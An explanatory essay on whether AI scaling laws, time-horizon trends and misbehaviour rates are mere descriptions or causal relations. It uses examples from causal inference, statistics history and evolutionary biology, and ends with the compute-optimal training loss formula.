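# Scaling laws and failure rates in AI forecasting: descriptions or causes?

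## The regularities and the ways they are read

A statistical regularity is a stable pattern in aggregate data, such as a fitted curve, a trend or a rate. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on such patterns because nobody can yet predict what a large language model will do from the design of its network alone. Developers consult curves linking computing power to performance before they commit to an expensive training run. Forecasters extend trends in what released systems can do, and safety teams report the percentage of test conversations in which a model misbehaves.

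Any of these patterns can be accurate without showing what would happen if people acted differently, for instance if a company bought half as many chips or trained its models by another method. On the *descriptive reading*, a regularity summarises the observed cases and does not by itself show what an action would change. On the *causal reading*, it also shows how the outcome would change if someone deliberately changed one of its quantities. Both readings use the same graph and numbers, and writers on AI often switch between them without saying so.

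### A curve, a trend and a rate

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that links a language model's training loss to the model's size, the amount of text it trained on, or the amount of computation ("compute") used to train it. *Training loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often measure this error on text they held back from training, and then call it test loss.

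A power law has the form y = a·x^k, where a and k are constants. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) gives the example of a square, whose area grows as the side length to the power 2. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + k·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope k on a graph with logarithmic axes. Such lines look steeper than they are. In well-known graphs that OpenAI published in 2020, the slope for compute is about −0.05, so bringing the loss down from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out.

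A trend over calendar time has a date on the horizontal axis instead of a resource. The most influential example comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which measures the *time horizon* of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR estimates how long software engineers need for each of 228 tasks, largely by timing them. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4. The horizons rise exponentially when plotted against the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian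 stress that the dates are used only to plot the horizons, not to estimate them.

A *misbehaviour rate* is the share of a model's responses or runs, over a given set of inputs, that a grader labels as showing an unwanted behaviour. The grader may be a person or a second language model with written instructions. If a safety team sends a chatbot 10,000 requests for help with fraud and the grader marks 120 of the replies as real help, the rate is 1.2%. Changing the model, the requests or the grader can change the rate.

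### Summarising, predicting and acting

The least ambitious way to use a regularity is as a summary. METR's finding that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 summarizes a set of data points in one figure, and whether it is true depends only on those points. Some researchers take care to claim no more than this. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) applied METR's method to 50 problems in computational mathematics and drew a line through the best models of each period. They call the result, about 75 days, a "descriptive doubling time".

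A forecaster who extends such a line by two years assumes that whatever produced the pattern will keep producing it. The forecast can be right even if the forecaster doesn't know what produced the pattern.

Engineers also use scaling laws to plan larger models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain that engineers try out designs on small models and small datasets, then expect performance to improve along the curve when they train the large one. Choosing the size of the next model this way assumes that making it larger will itself lower the loss. An accurate record of past scores may not be enough to support that causal claim. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) describes a team that runs a question-answering service and must decide whether to buy a larger model or run its current one many times per question. A published study reports that the repeated runs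 score higher for the same compute. However, the study may count a question as solved if any one of 100 answers is correct, while the team's users receive a single answer. The team could therefore lose money by acting on the study even if all its measurements are correct.

### The barometer

A barometer is the standard illustration of the difference between predicting and acting. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) discusses this case and notes that someone who only wants to predict from evidence has no technical need for causal knowledge. That knowledge becomes necessary when an outside action alters part of the system.

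Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, writes the difference as two kinds of conditional probability:

- P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has *observed* X to have the value x.
- P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that someone has *set* X to x by deliberate action.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the observational probability from a table of how often barometer readings and storms occur together, but the table doesn't show what happens when someone moves the needle by hand.

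Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the pressure be low on 20 days in 100, let storms follow on 80% of the low-pressure days and on 5% of the others, and let the barometer never err. Storms then occur on 20% of all days (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). On days with a low reading the figure is 80%, so P(storm | reading = low) = 0.80. To find the effect of setting the reading, Pearl starts from the mechanisms that generate the data:

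P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

An action that fixes the reading replaces only the mechanism by which pressure sets the reading. The distribution of pressure and its effect on storms do not change, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.20, the same as on any day. If the reading did cause storms, and nothing else linked the two, the observational and interventional probabilities would be equal.

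### Intervention, confounding and invariance

An *intervention* is a change to one quantity made from outside, leaving its other causes and the outcome's other causes alone. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, explains these conditions using a drug trial. Experimenters spoil the trial if they give the drug to the healthier patients, who would have recovered more often anyway. They also spoil it if patients learn which group they are in, since hope rather than the drug may help some of them recover. Woodward also suggests an intervention on a barometer, in which a random number generator chooses a high or low reading and a nail driven through the dial holds it there. The correlation between readings and storms would then disappear.

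AI developers rarely change one thing at a time. A company that trains a larger model two years after its last one will usually also use new data and a revised training procedure, so the difference between the two models cannot be attributed to size alone.

*Confounding* occurs when two quantities are correlated because something else influences both, as air pressure influences barometer readings and storms. Released AI models "confound architecture with data, recipe, and scale", according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which concludes that no measurement of such models can settle its own causal claim about architecture. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes scaling laws fitted to controlled training runs from "observational" ones, which researchers fit across models that other people trained. It cites evidence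 that extra training on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable while mixing in effects of time.

Pearl shows that passive data can reveal the effect of an action, even without an experiment, if the analyst knows which quantities influence which and has measured the relevant common causes. For example, if a barometer is slightly erratic and the pressure is recorded separately, an analyst could compare days of equal pressure and find that the barometer's reading made no further difference to the weather. But outsiders seldom know this much about commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data in full.

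Without such knowledge, collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives two systems of equations that imply exactly the same correlations among three measured quantities but differ on whether changing one quantity would change another. Emadi applies this point to AI, arguing that a million further observations are no substitute for one experiment that distinguishes between two causal explanations.

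A relation is *invariant* if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on its inputs or when background conditions shift. Woodward argues that the causal reading depends on whether the relation survives interventions on its own quantities. Almost any pattern survives some changes in the background. His example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would still have been true if Mars had been in a different place, but putting a penny into that pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. The fact that a pattern has held for a long time is therefore weak evidence that anyone can use it to bring about a change.

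In METR's time-horizon trend, a model's release date predicts its horizon only because so much else has changed by the time a later model comes out. If a company finished a model and delayed its release by six months, the model's horizon on METR's tasks would stay the same, but its point on the chart would move right, off the trend line.

Invariance also comes in degrees. Woodward counts a relation as causal within the range of interventions under which it holds, even if it breaks down outside that range. So the causal reading of a scaling law does not require the law to hold for every model at every size.

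### How the wording slides

Forethought describes scaling laws as "statistical relationships which govern how AI capabilities improve". *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the newsletter Interconnects, uses the more sober term "numerical regression", and a regression cannot govern anything. Forethought's sentence is true only if a developer who gave a model more parameters, data or compute, and changed nothing else, would get a more capable model, by a predictable amount. That requires extra resources to lower the loss and a lower loss to bring greater abilities. OpenAI's 2020 graphs concern only the loss. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* has a parallel case from public health. An official may know how a policy will change the amount of cholesterol people eat, but predicting its effect on heart disease also requires knowing how diet affects cholesterol in the blood and how that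 affects the heart.

Writers often say that something "drives" a trend over time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write that METR's trend is "arguably driven by exponential growth in compute". This would be true if the time horizon would have grown more slowly had compute grown more slowly. Unusually, they state this causal claim explicitly, calling the two growth rates "causally proportional", and they build a model to defend it.

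A claim about misbehaviour rates, such as "a 1.2% failure rate will cause thousands of people to receive help with fraud", has a sensible meaning even though philosophers dispute whether a population-level figure can be a cause at all. It can mean that the model will meet similar requests in use and answer them as it did in the test, and that retraining it to lower the rate would lower the number of harmful replies. But the safety team could also lower the rate by dropping the hardest requests from the test or loosening the grader's instructions, and neither change would affect the replies users get.

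### When a description is enough

A description is enough to forecast a process that nobody disturbs. This condition is demanding, because a forecaster who extends METR's trend line assumes that spending on chips, hiring of researchers and the supply of new training methods will all continue much as before.

Whitfill and colleagues examined what would happen if growth in compute slowed. They projected that models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2029 if the 2025 trend continued, and in 2033 if compute growth slowed as OpenAI's spending projections imply. The four-year delay comes from causal assumptions. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute. Given these assumptions and the steady past growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, halving the growth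 rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The two trends alone could not establish this result. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not either influences the other. The same trends could have appeared if human ingenuity had been the limit on better algorithms, and a shortage of chips would then matter less. Whitfill and colleagues concede that their assumption is contestable. In an appendix, they add researchers' labour to the model and find that the main equation still holds if labour and compute grow at similar rates. Under that model, if labour kept growing while compute slowed, the horizon's growth would slow by less than the headline forecast implies.

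For evidence beyond the trends, they also examined two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but are trained in nearly the same way. The horizon, which they mostly estimated from other benchmarks, rose roughly in a straight line with training compute on logarithmic axes. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation. They do not regard this as decisive. It supports the link from training compute to the horizon with algorithms held fixed, but the forecast also depends on a link from experiments to better algorithms, which this evidence does not test.

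Developers can also change the process behind a regularity by altering how a model is trained or who uses it. Emadi notes that a scaling law gets its precision from a particular model family, body of data and training procedure. A developer who adopts a new training method can therefore rely on the old curve only if the relation stays the same under the new method. Releasing a model more widely changes the mix of requests it receives. The misbehaviour rate in a trial with a few business customers may then be a poor guide to the rate among the general public, even if the model would answer every request exactly as before.

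## Whether an aggregate can be a cause, and how to tell

The argument over whether a rate can cause anything began with crime statistics in the nineteenth century, and philosophers of biology reopened it in 2002 over natural selection. Their examples and later work on causal models suggest four tests of whether changing an aggregate, such as a rate, a total or an average, would change anything else.

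### Crime rates and constant causes

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and social statistician, observed that the number of murders in France stayed close to the same mean from year to year, as did the percentage committed by strangulation. According to Romizi's *Statistical Thinking between Natural and Social Sciences*, he explained these regularities by distinguishing two kinds of cause. Constant causes, such as the state of a society, influence everyone and fix the mean. Accidental causes, such as the free decisions of individuals, scatter single cases around the mean and cancel out in large numbers, as an astronomer's small errors do over many measurements of one star. Quetelet concluded that statisticians could predict next year's murders nearly as well as next year's births, as long as society stayed organised in the same way.

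An invented example shows how much of this is arithmetic. Suppose that 30 million people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing a murder in a given year, independently of one another. The expected number of murders is 300 and the standard deviation is about 17, so in 19 years out of 20 the count will lie between about 266 and 334 without any force holding it there. But the calculation assumes the 1 in 100,000, and Quetelet was right that something must keep the average chance steady. The steady total can't show what does. Poverty, the law and the age of the population may all have stayed the same for ten years, and we can't measure a cause's effect from a period in which it never varied.

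In *Society prepares the crimes*, Hacking (1990) discusses statistical fatalism, the worry that if statisticians already know how many murders will happen next year, somebody will have to commit them. He reproduces a reply from London in July 1860 that someone who ventilates a mine replaces one law of accidents with another. The old accident rate described mines with bad air, and it did not compel any miner to die. Hacking adds that people who collect statistics then change the conditions behind them, and so change the laws they had found. Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique.

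Quetelet's successors also disagreed about where an explanation should start. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle took the regularities as proof that history could be a science like any other. The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp complained in 1871–72 that Quetelet started from the constancy of the whole and limited the individual to fit it. Knapp wanted to start from individuals and use them to explain why the whole stays constant.

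The French sociologist Émile Durkheim took the opposite view to Knapp's. In *Suicide* (1897) he argued that collective tendencies are real forces that dominate individual minds, not just a way of talking about averages. One of his reasons was that different people kill themselves each year while a society's suicide rate barely changes, so the cause must lie outside the individuals. But as the murder example shows, a stable rate doesn't establish this, because new people with the same average risk will produce nearly the same rate whether that risk comes from a collective force or from millions of separate circumstances.

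Durkheim's position is easier to defend if the collective force is a social condition, such as how closely a community binds its members together. A government or a church might change that condition, and fewer people might then kill themselves. But the suicide rate is just the number of suicides divided by the number of people, so it can't cause the suicides it counts, though it can have other effects, for example if a newspaper prints it and a minister responds.

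### Galton's regression

Francis Galton, an English scientist who studied heredity, found that the relatives of exceptional people tend to be closer to the average. He called this "reversion to mediocrity", and statisticians now call it regression to the mean. Galton explained it without a force that pulls families back towards the middle, although it looks like the work of one. Ariew (2013) recounts in *Statistically autonomous explanations* that Galton showed that regression follows mathematically from the Normal Law (the bell curve), and demonstrated it with a quincunx, a machine that drops lead shot. Hacking calls this kind of explanation autonomous, meaning that it does not cite causes.

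Suppose the heights of fathers and sons follow the same bell curve and have correlation r. Fathers who are d centimetres above the mean then have sons who are, on average, r × d centimetres above it. If r = 0.5, fathers 10 cm above the mean have sons who are, on average, 5 cm above it. The formula also works in reverse. Sons 10 cm above the mean have fathers who are, on average, only 5 cm above it, and a force acting on the sons could hardly explain that.

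The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests 20 versions of a chatbot on a small set of prompts and releases the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate. Part of that version's good result was probably luck, so its rate will tend to be higher on a second test, even if nobody has changed the model.

However, Galton's explanation takes the correlation of 0.5 as given. Shared genes could produce it, and so could families eating the same food for generations. Regression would be the same in either case, but the results would differ if a charity fed one generation of boys better. An autonomous explanation can therefore account fully for a pattern without helping someone who wants to change it.

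### Adding up births and deaths

André Ariew argues that twentieth-century population genetics explains natural selection in the way that Galton explained regression. His view is a version of what philosophers of biology call statisticalism. Ariew defended statisticalism in two papers in 2002, one with Mohan Matthen and the other with Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens.

In the usual account, natural selection changes a population because some heritable traits help their bearers survive and reproduce. Genetic drift changes it by chance, for instance when a storm happens to kill most of the brown beetles and spare the green ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, biologists and philosophers agree on little about drift except that it involves chance. Statisticalists accept that individual births, deaths and matings have causes, but deny that selection and drift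 are further causes acting on the population. They think a biologist who speaks of selection is summarising many individual events.

Much of their case rests on equations that hold whatever the causes are. One is the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) / W̄

Here Z is a trait, W is the number of offspring an individual has, and W̄ is the average of W. Cov(Z, W) is the covariance of Z and W, which measures how much they vary together. ΔZ̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Take four insects with wings 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm long, which have 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring, and suppose that offspring exactly resemble their parents. The average wing length is 2.5 mm among the parents and 3.125 mm among the eight offspring, a rise of 0.625 mm. Dividing the covariance, 1.25, by the average number of offspring, 2, also gives 0.625. The equation would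 give the right answer whether long wings helped the insects escape from birds or the long-winged insects just happened to live near more food.

Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, agrees that the Price equation is a mathematical truth but argues that this makes it useless for prediction: "No causal assumption in, no prediction out". To work out the right-hand side, a biologist must already know how many offspring each insect had. With that information, and the knowledge that offspring resemble their parents, the biologist already knows what the next generation looks like.

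The equations that biologists do use for prediction rest on further assumptions. Otsuka derives one such equation, the breeder's equation, from a causal model in which genes affect a trait, the trait affects the number of offspring, and offspring inherit the genes. In this model, the predicted change in the trait is proportional to β, which is how much an individual's number of offspring would change if its trait were increased by one unit. If β is zero, selection does not change the trait, however strongly the trait and the number of offspring are correlated.

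For example, birds that grow up with plenty of food might have both longer tails and more chicks. Tail length would then predict the number of chicks, but the next generation would not have longer tails, because the difference in length was not genetic. Food is a confounder, like air pressure in the barometer example. Field biologists test for such confounders. Otsuka cites a study in which Malte Andersson altered the tails of widowbirds and found that longer tails improved the birds' chances of mating.

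This is a strong reply to the claim that biologists need only statistics. It leaves open whether selection is a cause at the level of the population, since β describes how a trait affects the individual that has it. On that question, Roberta Millstein and colleagues point out that an equation alone doesn't determine what it represents. The formula (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q² gives both the areas of the pieces of a divided square and the frequencies of gene combinations in a population. They argue that biologists use the mathematics of drift to represent a real physical process of sampling. Otsuka thinks they still have to show that this process produces the behaviour the mathematics describes.

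### Twenty founders or four thousand

In *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, Reisman and Forber (2005) propose that a variable is a cause if manipulating it in a suitably controlled experiment produces a systematic change in another variable. They argue that biologists can manipulate selection and drift in this way, and their main example is a fruit fly experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957.

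Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, describes an experiment by Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky. They started from a source population of mixed geographic origin, in which two variants of one chromosome were equally common, and founded some populations with 20 flies and others with 4,000. All the populations then reached similar sizes, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 adults, so only the number of founders differed. The frequencies of the two variants ended up differing more among the populations with 20 founders than among those with 4,000.

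The number of founders is a property of a group, since no single fly has it. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky set this number and the spread of outcomes changed, which meets Reisman and Forber's standard. A statisticalist could still object that they manipulated the number of founders and not drift. The objection has some force if "drift" is only a name for the spread of outcomes, because the spread is then the effect.

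Bourrat accepts that the manipulation worked but thinks that another variable explains more. How well a chromosome variant spreads depends partly on the other genes its carriers have. In a small group of founders, the carriers of one variant may by chance have better genes than the carriers of the other. In his simplified example, each fly carries variant A or B plus one of ten equally common background genes. With ten A flies and ten B flies, the chance that a given A fly has at least one B counterpart with the same background gene is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 2,000 of each, it is practically 100%, so chance differences in background genes even out.

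If all the flies had the same background genes, this source of scatter would, in principle, disappear regardless of the number of founders. Dobzhansky and N. P. Spassky came close to testing this in 1962. They founded ten populations with 20 flies each. In five, all the founders descended from a single pair, while in the other five they descended from parents of different geographic origins. The single-pair populations varied much less in how they evolved, even though all ten had the same number of founders.

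Bourrat concludes that the genetic background is the better explanation because its relation to the outcome is more invariant, since it would hold whatever the number of founders. He also calls it an individual-level cause, since each gene has its own background. That label is less convincing, because Dobzhansky and Spassky changed the diversity of the founders, which is a property of the group and not of any single fly. Their result shows that the number of founders matters mainly because it affects diversity, not that properties of populations have no effects. Bourrat allows that the number of founders could be an irreducible population-level cause if reproduction is partly random at the most basic level.

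### The sure-thing principle

Walsh tried in 2010 to show that the fitness of a type can't be a cause, regardless of experimental results. Fitness here is roughly how fast a type tends to increase relative to others. His argument uses Pearl's version of the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make it more likely in the whole population, provided the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups.

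The principle rules out Simpson's paradox, a reversal that often arises in observed data. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones, but 80% of the patients who take it are severe cases, compared with 20% of those who don't. Overall, 58% of the patients who take the drug recover, compared with 72% of the others. The reversal disappears if doctors assign the drug at random in a population that is half mild and half severe, since 70% then recover with the drug and 60% without it. Both groups now have the same mix of cases, so an improvement in every subgroup must raise the overall rate.

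Walsh claimed that fitness undergoes reversals of this kind that no experiment could remove. He relied on geneticist John Gillespie's model, in which two types differ in how much their numbers of offspring vary. If each type has about one offspring on average, its tendency to spread is roughly its mean number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size N. Variability is a disadvantage because a lucky type also enlarges the total, so its share rises less in a good year than it falls in an equally bad one. In a large population, one individual's luck hardly affects the total, so the disadvantage vanishes.

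Let type A have a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 1, and type B a mean of 1.02 and a variance of 2. The values of mean minus variance / N are then:

| Population size | Type A | Type B | Favoured type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 | A |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | B |

A biologist could describe the same 100 organisms as five groups of 20, in which case type A seems fitter in every group, or as one population, in which case type B is fitter. Walsh inferred that fitness depends on how someone chooses to describe a population, and that no real cause depends on that.

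Otsuka and three colleagues replied in 2011 that Walsh had overlooked what N stands for in biology, which is the number of organisms that actually compete with one another. If the five groups live on separate islands, N is 20, and type A tends to gain on every island and therefore in the total. If all 100 organisms live together, N is 100 and B tends to gain, however a biologist groups them on paper. Moving the organisms to islands would reverse the result, but it would also physically change one of the causes of the outcome, and the sure-thing principle does not require a trait to have the same effect after such a change. They also argued that Walsh had confused ordinary probabilities with Pearl's probabilities under intervention.

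The reply defeats Walsh's argument, although it does not prove that fitness is a cause. It also refutes the idea that a cause must have the same effect in every context. Otsuka gives the example that his speeding tickets raise his car insurance premium, even though the premium also depends on the records of thousands of other drivers.

### Two kinds of cholesterol

Reisman and Forber's criterion assumes that it is clear what changing a variable involves, but for a total or an average it often isn't. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines explained the problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), using the example of total cholesterol. In their simplified version, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. An instruction to raise a patient's total cholesterol does not specify which to raise.

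With invented numbers, take a patient whose LDL is 130 and whose HDL is 50, in the usual units, so that the total is 180. Let the risk of heart disease be 10%, and let it rise by 0.1 percentage points for each extra unit of LDL and fall by 0.2 points for each extra unit of HDL. There are then many ways to raise the total to 200:

| How the total reaches 200 | LDL | HDL | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from LDL | 150 | 50 | 12.0% |
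| Four-fifths from LDL | 146 | 54 | 10.8% |
| Half from each | 140 | 60 | 9.0% |
| All from HDL | 130 | 70 | 6.0% |

The probability of heart disease given do(total = 200) therefore has no single value. An observational study would not reveal this problem. If people's totals had risen mostly because of a fatty diet that added four units of LDL for each unit of HDL, the study would show risk rising smoothly with the total. That relation would predict risk well as long as diets stayed the same, but it would mislead a doctor who prescribed a new drug that raised only HDL.

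This problem differs from confounding, because in the table cholesterol does affect heart disease and no hidden third factor is involved. A perfectly randomised trial of one drug would measure that drug's effect correctly, but no one could use the result to find the effect of "raising total cholesterol", because raising it has no single effect.

Many quantities in AI research are aggregates of this kind. A developer can spend extra training compute on a bigger model or on more text. A misbehaviour rate combines results from many kinds of request, so it can fall because the mix of requests changes, even if the model's response to each kind stays the same (a composition effect).

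### When the details stop mattering

Some aggregates do have a single effect. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of its molecules, and an enormous number of molecular arrangements give the same temperature. A sealed balloon of warm helium expands to the same size under almost all of them, so we can predict its size without knowing how any particular molecule is moving.

The physicists who developed this theory compared molecules to people. Romizi quotes James Clerk Maxwell likening his method to that of officials who sort a census into groups because they can't follow each person's history. Ludwig Boltzmann cited Buckle's finding that the numbers of marriages and crimes stay constant as long as external circumstances don't change much, and said that molecules behave the same way. Historians disagree about whether these remarks were more than a teaching aid. In any case,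 an experimenter can heat a gas in several different ways and see whether it expands by the same amount, but this kind of check is seldom possible with social statistics.

In later work on explanation, Woodward stated the general condition, which he called *conditional irrelevance*. Given the aggregate, the details of its components are irrelevant to an outcome if changing those details while holding the aggregate fixed doesn't change the outcome. Temperature meets this condition for the size of a balloon, with negligible exceptions, but total cholesterol doesn't meet it for heart disease.

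Computer scientists have turned the idea into a formal relation between two causal models, one detailed and one coarse. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave a definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It has the following ingredients:

- a detailed model with variables L, such as LDL, HDL and heart disease;
- a coarse model with variables H, such as total cholesterol and heart disease;
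- a rule τ that converts each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding LDL and HDL together;
- a list of allowed interventions on the detailed model, and a rule ω that matches each of them to an intervention on the coarse model.

The coarse model is consistent with the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P(L | do(i))) = P(H | do(ω(i)))

An analyst who intervenes on the details, runs the detailed model and then summarises the result must get the same probabilities as one who summarises first and then makes the matching intervention on the summary. In the cholesterol example, the detailed model gives a risk of 12% when LDL is set to 150 and HDL to 50, and 6% when LDL is set to 130 and HDL to 70. Both interventions match do(total = 200), but the coarse model can give only one number for do(total = 200), so it must be wrong for at least one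 of them.

Whether the coarse model passes depends on the list of allowed interventions. If the list contained only diets that add LDL and HDL in a ratio of four to one, the model would pass, with a risk of 10.8% at a total of 200. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected that the definition gives the analyst so much freedom in choosing this list and the matching rule that two models with little in common can count as consistent. In their stricter definitions, τ itself determines which interventions match. For instance, setting LDL to 150 and leaving HDL alone matches no intervention on the total, because the total could still take many values. Their *strong abstraction* also requires the coarse model to be right about every possible intervention on its own variables.

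Few quantities outside physics would satisfy such a condition exactly. Beckers and Halpern, working with Frederick Eberhardt, therefore also defined approximate abstraction, which measures how much the answers from the two routes differ. This standard is more useful for AI forecasting, where an error of a few per cent may not matter to a company deciding how many chips to buy.

### Four tests

These arguments and examples yield four tests of the claim that an aggregate Q is a cause of an outcome Y:

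1. Someone could set Q by a well-defined intervention, that is, an action that gives Q a stated value and affects Y only through Q, if at all.
2. The relation holds when someone sets Q, and not only when they observe it. For each value q in question, P(Y | do(Q = q)) matches what the relation predicts, and it is not the same for every q.
3. The relation holds however Q reaches its value. If two settings of the components, c₁ and c₂, both make Q equal to q, then P(Y | do(c₁)) = P(Y | do(c₂)), to the accuracy that the user needs.
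4. The relation holds over a stated range of changed conditions. The person making the claim names the values of Q and the background circumstances for which it should pass tests 2 and 3.

A barometer reading and the release date of an AI model both pass test 1 but fail test 2, because setting the reading doesn't change the weather and setting the date doesn't change the model's abilities. A murder rate fails test 1 if the outcome is the murders it counts, because the only way to change the rate is to add or prevent some of those murders.

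Total cholesterol fails test 3, but a claim that fails this test can sometimes be repaired in one of two ways. A doctor can restrict the claim to one way of changing the total, such as a particular diet, or replace it with separate claims about LDL and HDL. A safety team that wants to treat a falling misbehaviour rate as a sign of fewer harmful replies has the same choice. It can keep the test requests and the grader fixed so that only changes to the model can move the rate, or it can report a separate rate for each kind of request.

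The number of founders in the fruit-fly experiments passes tests 1 and 2. Whether it passes test 3 depends on which flies the experimenter picks, because 20 descendants of one pair give different results from 20 flies of mixed origin. A careful claim would be that fewer founders cause more scatter when the experimenter draws them at random from a diverse population. This specifies how the number is set, as test 3 requires, and states a background condition, as test 4 requires.

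No relation outside fundamental physics holds under all conditions, so test 4 requires only an honest statement of the range over which the relation holds. It is the hardest of the four tests for forecasters because a forecast about larger models or later years usually concerns values of Q that nobody has reached, and experiments at smaller values can't directly show that the relation will continue to hold.

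### What a mechanism adds

A relation can pass all four tests while nobody knows why it holds. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) uses the example of the gas law, pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is temperature. Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law helps to explain why, because it shows how the volume depends on the temperature, and Anna could have kept the balloon intact by heating it less. This explanation works without mentioning molecules.

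The gas law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates the fact more precisely. Siegel and Craver compare such answers to the old joke that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". An explanation has to describe the parts of the gas and how they interact. When the gas is heated, its molecules move faster and hit the walls of the balloon harder and more often. They call this a *constitutive* explanation, as opposed to the *etiological* explanation that traces the burst balloon back to the hair dryer.

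Knowing the mechanism also helps predict where a law will fail. The gas law leaves out the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. Both matter when a gas is dense or cold, so a physicist can predict where the law will begin to fail before anyone has measured it there. Test 4 needs this kind of evidence when experiments can't reach the region of interest. Knowing the mechanism can also show that a relation was never causal. High tide follows low tide, but someone who knows about the moon's gravity will not expect to prevent a high tide by interfering with the low one.

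The temperature of a gas is a fact about how fast its molecules are moving, not an extra force that pushes on the balloon alongside them. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober pointed out in 2007 that a fair test of a large-scale cause can't involve changing it while holding its components fixed. No experimenter could raise the temperature of a gas and leave every molecule moving as before, so no experiment could test one against the other. When statisticalists and Bourrat look for the real causes among individuals, they are somewhat drawn to the opposing view that temperature has no causal role left once the molecules have explained everything.

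Two quantities do compete as causes if someone can change either without changing the other. The number of founders and the diversity of their genes can be changed separately, which is why Dobzhansky and Spassky could hold the number at 20 and vary the ancestry to test the effect of diversity. The same is true of a language model's size and the quality of its training text. A company can enlarge a model without improving the text, so an experiment can show how much each has contributed to a better model.

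## Scaling laws for training loss

Researchers run this kind of experiment whenever they make a scaling law. They choose each model's size and the amount of text it trains on, then record the loss. Because they set both quantities themselves, the causal reading has better support here than for most statistics about AI. Experiments can still mislead, though, and the two best-known scaling laws led to conflicting advice for developers about how to divide the same amount of computing between model size and training text.

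### How researchers fit the curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training. Hoffmann and colleagues then fitted a formula to the final losses:

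L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training. For a single token it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the average over many tokens.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens the model trained on.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove.
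- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. B and β play the same roles as A and α.

The researchers chose the five constants that brought the formula's predictions closest to the observed losses on a logarithmic scale. Their measure of closeness limited the influence of runs far from the curve.

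*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a full set of constants for C4, a public collection of web text, using data points from the same experiments. They are E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.3527. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.87 + 521/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3527 + 1,488/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3527 ≈ 1.87 + 0.078 + 0.077 ≈ 2.02

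At this loss, predicting the next token is, on average, about as uncertain as picking among seven or eight equally likely options (e^2.02 ≈ 7.5). Most of the loss is E, which scaling cannot remove. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text would lower the loss by only about 0.017.

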